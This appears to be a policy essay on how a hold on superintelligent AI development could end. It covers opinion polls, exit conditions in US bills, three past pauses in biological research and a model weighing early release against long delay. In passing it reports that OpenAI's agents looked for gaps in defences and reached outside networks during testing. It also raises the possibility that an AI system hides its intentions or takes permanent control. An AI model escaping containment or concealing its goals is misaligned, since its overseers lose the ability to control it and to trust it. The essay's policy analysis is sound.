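| AI Policy Institute, June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Whether companies should wait to build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it | 82% agreed, 8% disagreed |
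| The same poll | A ban on systems more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% chose the ban, 17% no regulation |
| The same poll | A ban on more powerful systems, or mandatory safety standards | 21% chose the ban, 66% the standards |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026, 1,000 registered voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% opposed it |

Support for a ban was three times as high when the alternative was no regulation as when it was mandatory standards. In the question where the alternative was no regulation, the ban would last until research proved the systems safe, which is close to the Statement's first condition. A campaigner could cite that result as strong support for the Statement, an opponent could cite the result with mandatory standards as proof that people prefer regulation, and each would be right about the question they chose. The 82% is also probably a little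 high, because people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when a pollster offers no alternative.

The fall from 64% to 58% between the two Bryson Gillette surveys doesn't show that opposition has weakened. The earlier survey let people choose development after proof of safety, while the later one measured opposition to companies building superintelligence at all. The later survey also included only registered voters.

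The 2025 survey gives some idea of how much public support there would be if scientists reached a consensus. About 30% of adults said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, while about 34% would accept it once it was safe and controllable. Adding the 16% who already accepted development brings support to about 50%. If the ambiguous group, another 16%, were all persuaded too, support would reach 66%. The Statement does not define "strong" support, so a threshold of 60% could keep the prohibition in place for years after scientists had agreed, while a simple majority might end it quickly.

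Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, cited the survey to claim that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. Only about 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible", but the other 95% include people who would leave it to normal business processes and people with no clear view. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), published by the Institute, gives the more useful figure that 64% supported an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe. A pause may not have been their first choice, since 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and many people must have backed both.

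A poll's wording can also affect its results. Bryson Gillette told respondents in 2025 that superhuman AI might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that it could bring "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". People need some such explanation to answer at all, but a different one might produce a different result. In a YouGov poll of March 2025, 37% of adults were concerned that AI could cause the end of the human race. In September 2026, 73% told Quinnipiac that they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could "potentially threaten" human survival (Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). Opinion probably shifted in those 18 months, but it is also easier to worry about a potential threat than about the end of the human race.

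A poll's reliability also depends on how its respondents are recruited. Roser leaves out surveys of online panels that anyone can join, because they can be badly wrong. In one such survey, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, only 3% did. The AI Policy Institute used panels that anyone could join, so its exact percentages are less reliable than the large differences between the answers to its questions.

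Polls using different methods all show that Americans are uneasy about AI. All five surveys Roser compares found more negative than positive views. An October 2026 poll, reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred speed. This is good evidence that people would accept some delay, but it does not show how long a delay they would accept or how they would feel once it hurt them. A reader of *We're not ready* suspected that people who support a pause on scaling would turn against one that also stopped better chips, because it would eliminate many jobs and hurt the stock market.

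### A better test of consent

A government could choose a survey question before a hold begins and then ask it to randomly chosen people every six months. The question should describe the next step and the safety evidence, and offer a realistic alternative, such as a smaller step or another year's wait. The government could require the same majority in three surveys in a row, so that the events of a single week don't decide the result. That would take at least a year, though the surveys could run while researchers worked on safety.

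A deliberative poll would show what people think after they have learned more about the issue. Organisers choose citizens at random, give them balanced briefings, let them discuss the issue, and measure their views before and after. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* did this in October 2025 with 202 people from across the United States and compared them with a control group of 273. The participants discussed a Colorado law on AI systems that make decisions about things like jobs and housing, a much narrower subject than superintelligence. With 202 people, a result of 60% has a margin of error of about seven points. A poll on something as important as ending a hold would need a larger group, and somebody trusted by both sides would have to write the briefings.

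The Statement does not specify whose support counts, and an American poll cannot show whether the rest of the world consents. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a Gallup survey that found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. People can feel positive about today's AI and still oppose superintelligence, but a worldwide vote might end a hold sooner than an American one. Finke notes that most countries have little data on public support for limiting AI, so a global condition would first require surveys there.

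Polls also cannot show whether a system is safe. Respondents to the 2025 survey preferred that scientific organisations and national regulators decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, so many may not want the public to judge the technical evidence.

### How a long list can block the exit

The more conditions an exit rule contains, the more groups can keep the hold in place by preventing one of them from being met. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, shows how long such a list can become. It would stop the building and upgrading of AI data centres, not research itself, until Congress had passed laws that meet eight requirements:

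- The government reviews and approves AI products before release.
- Policies prevent AI from displacing workers.
- AI companies share their wealth with the public.
- New data centres do not raise electricity bills.
- They do not worsen climate change or harm the environment.
- Local communities can reject them.
- They receive no government subsidies.
- They create union jobs with strong labour standards.

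Even if all eight requirements were met, the moratorium would continue until a law expressly ended it. If each requirement had an independent 80% chance of becoming law within five years, the chance of all eight doing so would be 17%. With three requirements, it would be 51%. One large law could contain all eight, but opponents could then stop them all by blocking that law.

Many of these requirements may be good policy. But higher electricity bills do not make a superintelligence harder to control, and Congress could address those bills without stopping construction. The moratorium's supporters might also resist a compromise on electricity costs or union jobs because the moratorium gives them bargaining power.

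The other objection to a long list is that societies adapt to technology by using it. Companies improve their defences after attacks, and governments learn which workers need help when jobs start to disappear. Preparing for a system nobody has used may waste money on the wrong problems. This is a good argument for keeping existing models in use, which a capability hold allows. The argument is much weaker for dangers that society may not survive or be able to reverse, such as an engineered pandemic or a seizure of power.

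So far, experience with AI has not made Americans more willing to accept it. Roser shows that people who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by about two to one in 2021 and more than five to one in 2026. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, 39% of daily users supported unrestricted development, a higher share than in most other groups, but enthusiasts are also more likely to become daily users. Among people who scored high on a test of what current AI can do, 79% considered the risk of extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored low. More use and knowledge may therefore improve society's defences without producing the consent that the Statement requires.

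### Shorter lists and separate conditions

A shorter list would keep only the conditions whose failure could lead to a disaster that governments could not reverse after the hold ends. It would include security of model weights, defence against the worst misuse and limits on concentrated power, but not electricity bills. Job losses are a harder case, because governments can compensate people later, but sudden mass unemployment could also weaken the institutions that are supposed to control AI. A reasonable compromise is to require a funded emergency plan before the hold ends and fully reform work and taxes afterwards.

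A short list of conditions can be too easy to satisfy. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, another bill that Sanders later proposed with Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency was running and had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Congress could easily check that condition, but an agency can open and publish rules long before anyone has secured model weights or prepared for a pandemic. The condition works only if the rules require those things. The bill also counts systems that merely match people across a broad range of tasks as superintelligence, so the ban might stop much of the development that the agency was supposed to review.

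Staged release gives defenders a new model before everyone else. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos, which could find and exploit flaws in widely used software, only to a vetted group of partners working on defence. In the earlier cyber-repair example, a 90-day head start would let owners repair seven-eighths of the vulnerable machines before attackers had the same model. The head start would not help owners who had made no repairs by then, and thieves could end it early by stealing the weights.

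The method is less suited to other conditions. Vaccine makers might benefit from early access, but they would still need time for trials and production. Early access does little for displaced workers, and it can concentrate power further by giving a few chosen organisations a tool nobody else has. Like any limit on deployment, it applies only after a model has been trained, so it can't replace a rule about training.

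Governments could also set different conditions for different capabilities. Finke considers limits that apply directly to dangerous abilities, such as an AI's ability to copy itself without help, carry out advanced cyberattacks, or do a large share of the world's mental work. Governments could then raise the limit on cyberattack ability when defences improve, even if they had not finished their plans for job losses. Finke sees two obstacles: nobody has defined capability levels that developers cannot game, and governments may disagree about which valuable abilities to leave unrestricted.

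General-purpose training makes the separation harder, since one training run can improve a model's skills in biology, hacking and office work together. A regulator could still divide the conditions by stage. Before training, a developer would have to show that it could contain the model and protect its weights. Before release, it would have to meet the conditions for each dangerous ability found in testing, or release the model without access to those abilities if society was not ready for them. This division would be hard to apply to superintelligence, because people might be unable to contain the system while they finished preparing for its release. Governments would therefore have to prepare fully and obtain public consent before anyone began to build it.

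## How three pauses in biological research ended

Since 1974, scientists or governments have paused three kinds of biological research that they feared could start an epidemic. Each pause ended once somebody had written containment rules or a review procedure, although nobody had shown that the research was safe.

| | Recombinant DNA | H5N1 flu | Gain-of-function research |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Two types of experiment, worldwide | Work that could make the virus spread more easily between mammals | US government funding for making certain viruses more dangerous |
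| Start | July 1974 | January 2012 | October 2014 |
| Announced length | None | 60 days | None |
| Actual length | 7 months until scientists agreed to resume, 23 until official rules | About a year | 38 months |
| Exit condition | Better knowledge of the hazards, or adequate containment | None that outsiders could check | A broad deliberation and a new government policy |
| Who ended it | Scientists at a conference, then the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) | The researchers who had started it | The US health department, for its own funding |
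| In place at the end | Containment rules | Draft criteria for funding | A review procedure |

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, often so that bacteria will copy it. These bacteria were then mostly *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and some researchers feared that an altered strain could spread antibiotic resistance or genes from cancer-causing viruses. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to postpone the two types of experiment that worried them most. The pause would last until researchers had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. Either condition was enough, so work could resume under good containment even if the size of the risk was still unknown.

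In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume recombinant DNA research under strict guidelines, though some prominent participants objected. Berg and Singer (1995), who helped organise the conference, recall in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that it had few data for a scientific judgment. The participants instead agreed on how to proceed without the data. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* gives their two principles: researchers should build containment into the design of each experiment, and match it as closely as possible to the estimated risk.

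The NIH issued detailed rules based on this in June 1976. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, physical containment ranged from ordinary good laboratory practice to airlocks, protective clothing and showers on leaving. Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. A litre of dense culture can hold around a trillion bacteria, so some 10,000 might survive a spill, and physical barriers were still needed.

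Loosening the NIH's rules on recombinant DNA took longer than writing them. Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time, acknowledges in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the rules needed revision within six months. The molecular biologists who drafted them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who knew how unlikely the standard laboratory strain, K-12, was to cause an epidemic. But the NIH had not included a procedure for changing the rules, and they stayed almost unchanged for two and a half years. Opponents went to court, in one case to try to stop a study meant to assess the risk. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research, none of which became law.

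The revised rules of January 1979 included a procedure for changing them and for abolishing them once they were no longer needed. None of the nine treaties in Finke's survey has a comparable provision. The NIH then loosened the rules quickly, as Johnson (1982) describes in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*. In January 1980 it lowered the containment requirements for many experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80% of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted work with that strain altogether. Some scientists wanted to make all the remaining rules voluntary, but in 1982 the NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

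By 1995, researchers had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health, and most of the work was unregulated. This safety record does not show that the scientists at Asilomar had enough evidence to resume. They turned out to be right about the hazard, and their containment rules would have given some protection if they had been wrong. The NIH kept guidelines for decades for the work that was still regulated. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace them with a policy that covers all biohazards and removes red tape for low-risk research.

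### H5N1 flu, 2012 to 2013

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. Two laboratories altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study how flu spreads among people. They wanted to identify genetic changes that health officials could watch for in natural viruses, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*. A US advisory board first recommended that journals leave out details that could help someone make a weapon, but in March 2012 it supported publishing revised versions of the papers in full.

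By then the researchers had paused the work. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) reports that 39 of them, including both papers' main authors, announced a 60-day pause in January 2012. They wanted time to find "the best solutions for opportunities and challenges" that their work had created, but did not say how they would decide when they had found them. They extended the pause by almost eight months. Three leading flu researchers then called for work to resume, saying that some countries had met the conditions and others were close. In January 2013 the original group, with one more signatory, declared the pause over, so the people who ended it included those who most wanted to do the experiments.

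The main change that year was in the funding rules. In December 2012 the NIH discussed draft criteria with flu researchers from several countries. It issued the final version on 21 February 2013, a few weeks after the pause ended. A funder could support such an experiment only if the virus could also arise naturally, no safer method could answer the same question, and the laboratory could manage the risks, among other conditions. The criteria gave officials grounds to refuse a dangerous experiment, but did not establish that the paused experiments were safe.

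### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties, and the disputed kind makes a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. In 2014, US government laboratories shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. None of these accidents involved a deliberately enhanced pathogen, but they weakened confidence that even the best laboratories could contain one. In October the White House stopped funding projects that could be expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. Agencies could exempt work they judged urgently necessary for public health or national security.

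The pause would last until a "robust and broad deliberative process" produced a new policy. Outsiders could easily check whether that had happened, but any policy the process produced, strict or lax, would have met the condition. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* notes that the advisory board recommended ending the pause once the government had put an oversight framework in place, and the health department followed this advice.

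The scientific part took 19 months and included two symposia, a commissioned analysis of risks and benefits, and the advisory board's recommendations of May 2016. Officials then needed another 19 months to turn the recommendations into a working procedure. The health department ended the pause for its own funding in December 2017, but the pause remained in force for any other agency that had not set up a review.

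The deliberation produced a better definition of the research that needed special review. Earlier rules had listed particular viruses, while the new definition covered any experiment expected to produce a pathogen likely to spread widely and cause serious disease. Some researchers objected that nobody can know a pathogen's properties before making it. Epstein replies that it makes no sense to finish a project to find out whether anyone should have started it. Safety cases for AI models that nobody has trained yet face the same difficulty.

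### What the 2017 review missed

The health department reviewed only four proposals in seven years. It approved two with changes, funded only the less risky part of another, and rejected the last. But in a survey that Epstein cites, 63 of the 361 biosafety professionals who responded said their institution did research that might create enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Several of them may have worked at the same institution, and some may have misunderstood the definition. If they understood it correctly, the review missed most of the work it was meant to cover.

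Whether research needed the special review depended largely on how the funding agency interpreted the definition. For example, the NIH decided that coronavirus research it funded at the Wuhan Institute of Virology did not need the review, but it required the researchers to stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as much as the original. The NIH says the viruses in that project were too different from the one that causes COVID-19 to have produced it, though that virus's origin remains disputed. An AI regulator could have a similar problem if companies decided for themselves which models were advanced enough to need a safety case.

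The rule on safer alternatives required reviewers to ask whether a safer method could answer the same scientific question equally well. Evans (2018) criticises this rule in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, arguing that a different experiment may serve the same values. For instance, a study of better flu vaccines could protect people without revealing how H5N1 might become more contagious.

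### The suspension of 2025

The government had written a broader policy to replace the 2017 system, but it never took effect. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to start, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. PolicyRisk's *Crackdown* explains that agencies also had to suspend federally funded "dangerous" gain-of-function research at least until the new policy was complete. The White House missed its September deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

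The new policy, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order. It continues the suspension until agencies have issued guidance and set up the new review system. The policy gives agencies 90 days to create an independent review body and up to 180 days for the guidance, which could extend the suspension into January 2027. In September, 40 projects that agencies had suspended in 2025 were still on hold, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

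Some of the research will not resume with federal money. The policy bans funding for experiments with a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily or resists treatment, if the consequences for society could be serious. The review body will check that borderline projects do not fall under the ban. Officials must review the policy at least every four years, but the ban has no exit criterion. For part of the work, a suspension that began with a 120-day timetable has therefore become an open-ended ban, the outcome Matthew Barnett feared for an AI pause.

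Scientists disagree about whether the new rules are an improvement. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long favoured stricter controls, said officials could apply them in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology expects the policy to make it harder to respond to outbreaks (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

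### Why the pauses overran

The H5N1 pause lasted about six times as long as its organisers had announced, and the new policy under the 2025 order took almost four times as long as planned. Two cases are too few to reliably estimate how far an AI pause would overrun, but a plausible cause of both delays is that people chose a date before they knew what rules they needed, who would write them and who would have to agree.

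A company can end its own hold quickly, as OpenAI did in October 2026, because it needs nobody else's approval. A hold that depends on new public rules will probably take much longer to end. The gain-of-function policy took 38 months in one country, even though officials could build on the H5N1 criteria of 2013. The five years Finke gives for writing the exit conditions of an international AI treaty may therefore be optimistic. Governments could save time by drafting the review procedure before a hold begins, since this work took half of the gain-of-function pause.

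### How far the comparison with AI goes

Only a few companies build frontier AI, just as only a small group of laboratories did the disputed flu research, so an agreement among a few organisations could cover most of the work. But the US government had a means of enforcement in biology that it mostly lacks in AI. The NIH funded the great majority of recombinant DNA research and could withdraw its money. Most companies followed the DNA rules voluntarily, but none of the later US policies binds privately funded research, and most frontier AI is privately funded.

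AI companies also have much more to lose from waiting, because they already compete for customers and investment. Little commercial work on recombinant DNA existed when the pause began, and products only became common from the mid-1980s. Even so, a Yale researcher complained at a 1973 meeting that safety precautions would reduce the number of grants and delay progress against cancer, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

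Containment worked better for recombinant DNA than it is likely to work for advanced AI. Researchers could weaken a bacterium before experimenting on it, and a bacterium does not look for gaps in a laboratory's defences, whereas OpenAI's agents have done so. Enhanced flu is a closer comparison to advanced AI because a single escape could start a pandemic that nobody could reverse.

Some risks are also hard to study without creating them. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, quotes Philippe Kourilsky, a biologist who remembered wondering at the conference how anyone could discover the real hazards "without taking a minimum of risk". The DNA rules addressed this by letting researchers begin with weakened bacteria and loosen the restrictions as they learned more. Raising AI capability in short steps is similar, but some dangers may appear only in the final system, just as a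 flu virus must become contagious before anyone can study how it spreads.

The requirement that an enhanced virus could also arise naturally has no clear equivalent in AI. That requirement limits researchers to threats that people might face anyway, so their findings have a realistic chance of being useful. Dangerous AI systems exist only if somebody builds them. A company could argue that it is preparing for a system a rival would otherwise build first, but the rival may be making the same argument.

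## Resuming too early against holding too long

The people who ended the biological pauses waited for new rules. They did not calculate whether another year of waiting would do more good than harm, although every exit rule involves that comparison. A small model makes the comparison explicit, using invented numbers for illustration only.

### A stopping problem

Suppose developers could release a powerful new system today. If they wait, safety research makes the release less dangerous, but people go without the benefits for longer. The total loss is

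total loss = p × exp(−t/τ) + d × t

- t is the length of the hold in years.
- p is the chance of catastrophe if developers release the system today.
- τ (the Greek letter tau) is the number of years safety research needs to cut that chance to about 37% of its starting level, so a small τ means fast progress.
- d is the cost of each year of delay, on a scale where a catastrophe costs 1. If d is 0.01, a year's delay is as bad as a 1% chance of catastrophe.

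The first part of the sum shrinks as the hold goes on, and the second part grows. The total is lowest when waiting any longer would cost more than the danger it removes, which happens at

t = τ × ln(p/(dτ))

If this number is negative, the best choice is to release immediately. With a starting danger of 20% (p = 0.2), the results are:

| τ | d | Best hold | Danger at release | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
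| 1 year | 0.01 | 3 years | 1% | 0.04 |
| 5 years | 0.01 | About 7 years | 5% | 0.12 |
| 50 years | 0.01 | None | 20% | 0.20 |
| 50 years | 0.0001 | About 184 years | 0.5% | 0.02 |

Slowing progress from a τ of 1 to a τ of 5 lengthens the hold. With a τ of 50, progress is so slow that the first year of waiting would lower the danger only from 20% to 19.6%. If a year of delay is as bad as a full percentage point of danger, the developers should not wait at all. If it is a hundredth as bad, they should wait 184 years. Two people who agree about the danger and the speed of research can therefore still disagree about whether to hold at all, because they differ on how bad a year of delay is.

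The danger that developers should accept at release also depends on the speed of research. It equals d × τ, so with d at 0.01 it is 1% when τ is 1 and 5% when τ is 5. It is higher when research is slow because another year of holding then reduces the danger by less. With p at 0.2 and the same d, no speed of research justifies a hold of more than about 7.4 years. A much longer hold makes sense only if the danger is greater or delay does less harm.

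The model omits several things that could change the answer:

- Researchers learn during a hold how fast they are progressing, so a sensible judge would keep revising the date.
- A rival outside the hold may release its own system first.
- People face other dangers while they wait, and safe AI might have reduced them.
- Progress may be quick at first and then stall, leaving a risk that no amount of waiting removes.
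- An overhang could make the restart too fast, or lost investment could make it too slow.

McAleese argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) that delay tends to lower the total risk to humanity's survival if the danger from AI is large compared with all other dangers combined, and tends to raise it if the danger from AI is small. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the same dangers and finds that accepting an AI risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. People who care only about their own survival should accept even more risk, so Binder warns that giving them better safety techniques may not always reduce the risk to everyone.

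### Bostrom's calculation for people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 62 million people die each year (170,000 a day), or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. If aligned superintelligence could prevent nearly all those deaths, and a catastrophe would kill everyone, d would be about 0.0075, close to the 0.01 in the illustration.

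Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average without it. With it, they would have about 1,400, because medicine would keep everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people a longer expected life when

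(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would fall to 33%.

He then lets people wait while safety improves. The best delay in his basic model is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ before a successful launch (1/40) and m₁ afterwards (1/1,400). The formula gives these delays:

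| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2 years |

The short delays depend heavily on the assumption of a constant death rate of 1/40, which means that 2.5% of people die each year, more than three times the actual share. With the actual share in the formula, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year rises from 8 months to about 11 years. That overcorrects somewhat, because the people now alive become more likely to die as they age. Still, the case for hurrying is weaker than the table suggests.

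Bostrom's later versions of the model are more realistic in other ways. Discounting future years of life by 3% a year lengthens the delay in the basic model. Assuming that life after superintelligence would be better as well as longer shortens it, and aversion to risk lengthens it again. The best launch date also differs between people. Those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose, and many of them cannot wait as long, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch.

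Bostrom's most important addition is that the best plan is often to build the system quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects very rapid safety progress in the first weeks or months after researchers have the real system to study, then about a year of fast progress, then diminishing returns. A capability hold instead stops developers before they have built the system.

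This advice works only if people can safely contain the system while they study it. In Bostrom's models, catastrophe comes from launching the system, but OpenAI's models reached outside networks during testing and training. If part of the danger begins when developers build the system, those who hurry to build it face that danger sooner and with less preparation. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

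### Future generations and consent

Bostrom counts only people alive now. According to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he had planned a second analysis of humanity's long-term survival, but set it aside for future work that "might never get done". Häggström replies in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom is responsible for choosing which question to answer first. If everyone dies, no later generations will exist, whereas a delay of a few years harms those generations very little.

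Bostrom reached a very different answer when he counted future generations. In a 2003 essay he argued that delaying technology by more than 10 million years could be worthwhile if it lowered the risk to humanity's survival by one percentage point. That makes d about one billionth. With a starting danger of 20%, the best hold is 19 years if τ is 1, about 88 years if τ is 5, and 760 years if τ is 50. So even someone who cares overwhelmingly about future generations would resume after about two decades if safety research went quickly.

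Other threats to humanity's survival shorten these holds. Suppose safe superintelligence would remove a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes. The expected loss from each year of delay is then at least 0.001, and the best hold with τ at 50 falls from 760 years to 69.

Matthew Barnett, who opposed a pause in the 2023 debate, also questions whether the far future would be equally good after a very long delay. If human values are so fragile that AI developers could easily get them wrong, people might also lose them over thousands of years of cultural change. That is a fair objection to waiting millennia, but it has little force against a ten-year hold.

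Häggström also doubts that Bostrom's calculation reflects what living people want. He thinks most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence.

A footnote in Bostrom's paper allows the risk to be read as the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. On that reading, the simple calculation implies that killing 96% of people for certain would be worthwhile if the remaining 4% could live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would agree, which suggests that average life expectancy leaves out much of what people care about.

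### How a hold might never end

In 2023 Barnett put the chance at 10% to 50% that society would legally restrict advanced AI in a way that delayed its spread by more than ten years and had no predictable end. He described three ways this could happen:

- Governments could write an indefinite ban into law.
- They could keep extending a temporary one. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was supposed to last three months but became part of a plan to abandon it altogether.
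- They could make rules so strict that they amount to a ban. Barnett's example is American nuclear power, where new plants are legal but capacity has hardly grown since 1990.

Barnett expects governments to extend a hold by default, because nobody can prove that a system isn't hiding its intentions. Bostrom adds that people may put off the launch each time its date arrives, like a swimmer who keeps delaying getting into cold water. Power could also pass from one group of healthy, comfortable leaders to the next, each with good reason to wait a few more decades.

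Bostrom thinks competition would usually prevent a permanent hold, so he worries most about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion. Barnett similarly thinks that a country that broke a pause could become immensely rich, and that only something like a global police state could maintain a pause for more than a few decades. The risk of a permanent hold therefore comes mainly from tightly enforced worldwide agreements.

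Investors could also lose interest during a pause. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on cheaper chips and growing investment, and that investment depends on momentum. In wolajacy's view, a pause would probably frighten investors and bring an AI winter, when progress would come only from gradually improving chips. wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and thinks now may be the best chance to build it.

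This is a better reason to expect a slow restart than no restart. Companies could still sell existing models during a capability hold, so they would keep much of their revenue and many of their staff. The argument also conflicts with the fear of an overhang, because progress resumes slowly if investors stop paying for chips and may resume too fast if they keep paying. In the illustration with τ at 5 and d at 0.01, a slow restart would have to add more than eight years to the seven-year hold to make the hold worse than no hold, even if researchers learned nothing about safety in the extra time.

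Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt AI and then resume from a worse position. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a reply to an earlier essay of his, lists the advantages he sees in the present situation: little unused computing power, several competing developers, and a supply chain that liberal democracies control. It describes his argument as treating a pause like a random draw from a fixed set of possible futures, which is a bad bet for anyone whose present position is better than average. A hold differs from a random draw, though, because those who impose it can protect some of these advantages, for instance by limiting the stock of chips. Control of the supply chain would be harder to protect if other countries built their own.

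The deaths that earlier AI could have prevented are a more direct harm. Slow clinical trials reduce this harm less than one might expect, because even if new treatments take ten years to reach everyone, a one-year hold delays the whole schedule by a year and eventually leads to about a year's worth of preventable deaths. A stronger reply is that people may not need superintelligence to prevent many of them. In *Stop!*, Geoff Ralston (2026) proposes developing specialised systems instead, such as self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Using these tools to prevent deaths during a hold would reduce the harm it does.

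The worse it would be never to build the system, the more the risk of a permanent hold should count. With τ at 5 and d at 0.01, the best hold lowers the total loss from 0.20 to 0.12. If never building the system were as bad as a catastrophe, a 9% chance that the hold became permanent would cancel this gain. If it were a quarter as bad, it would take a chance of about 62% to cancel the gain. On Bostrom's assumptions, people alive today would lose 1,360 of a possible 1,400 years of life if the system were never built, which is nearly as bad for them as a catastrophe. For humanity's long-term future, a permanent hold would be much less bad than a catastrophe, because a surviving civilisation could still decide to build the system.

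### Why the pressure may favour resuming

Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that a hold would last for an extremely long time, because people will probably not forget about advanced AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She compares the fear of a permanent hold to a burning person refusing to have the fire put out in case they never get warm again. A commenter on *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* likewise expects people to want to resume once they have real reason to trust the systems.

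Companies face strong pressure to resume, as OpenAI's complaint about the cost of pausing suggests. Officials can face the opposite pressure, since the public may blame them if a disaster follows the lifting of a restriction but seldom blames them for a treatment that was never invented because a restriction stayed in place. Grace's argument is therefore stronger for voluntary holds than for bans that officials must lift.

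Rival countries can have reason to keep holding. Carlsmith gives an example in which the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither hurries. Your country has a strong reason to race if its rival is racing, but if the rival is holding, racing would raise the chance of extinction from 10% to 50%, so your country may prefer to hold even without outside enforcement. Each side may then keep holding as long as it trusts the other to do so, but a false suspicion could restart the race.

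### Which mistake people can undo

The main reason to fear an early release more than an overlong hold is that nobody can correct it after everyone has died or a system has taken control for good. A government that has held too long can still resume the following year, so that mistake is less likely to be irreversible for humanity as a whole. It can still do permanent harm, because people die in the meantime and an authoritarian state could use the delay to gain lasting power.

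In the illustration, a large mistake is also worse if the release is early than if it is late. With τ at 5 and d at 0.01, releasing immediately instead of after seven years adds 0.08 to the total loss, while holding for seven years too long adds 0.03. The difference is smaller for a three-year mistake, which adds 0.011 if the release is early and 0.007 if it is late. The hold could last nearly 20 years before it did worse than no hold. After that, each further year adds almost the full annual loss from delay, so the illustration supports tolerating an overrun but not a hold that never ends.

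### Testing the safeguards

An expiry date gives weak protection against a permanent hold, because the government that sets the date can usually move it, as Germany did. The protection is stronger if an extension requires a new vote. An expiry date gives no protection against resuming too early. If legislators expect fast progress and set a limit of three years, but τ turns out to be 5, the hold ends with the danger still at 11%.

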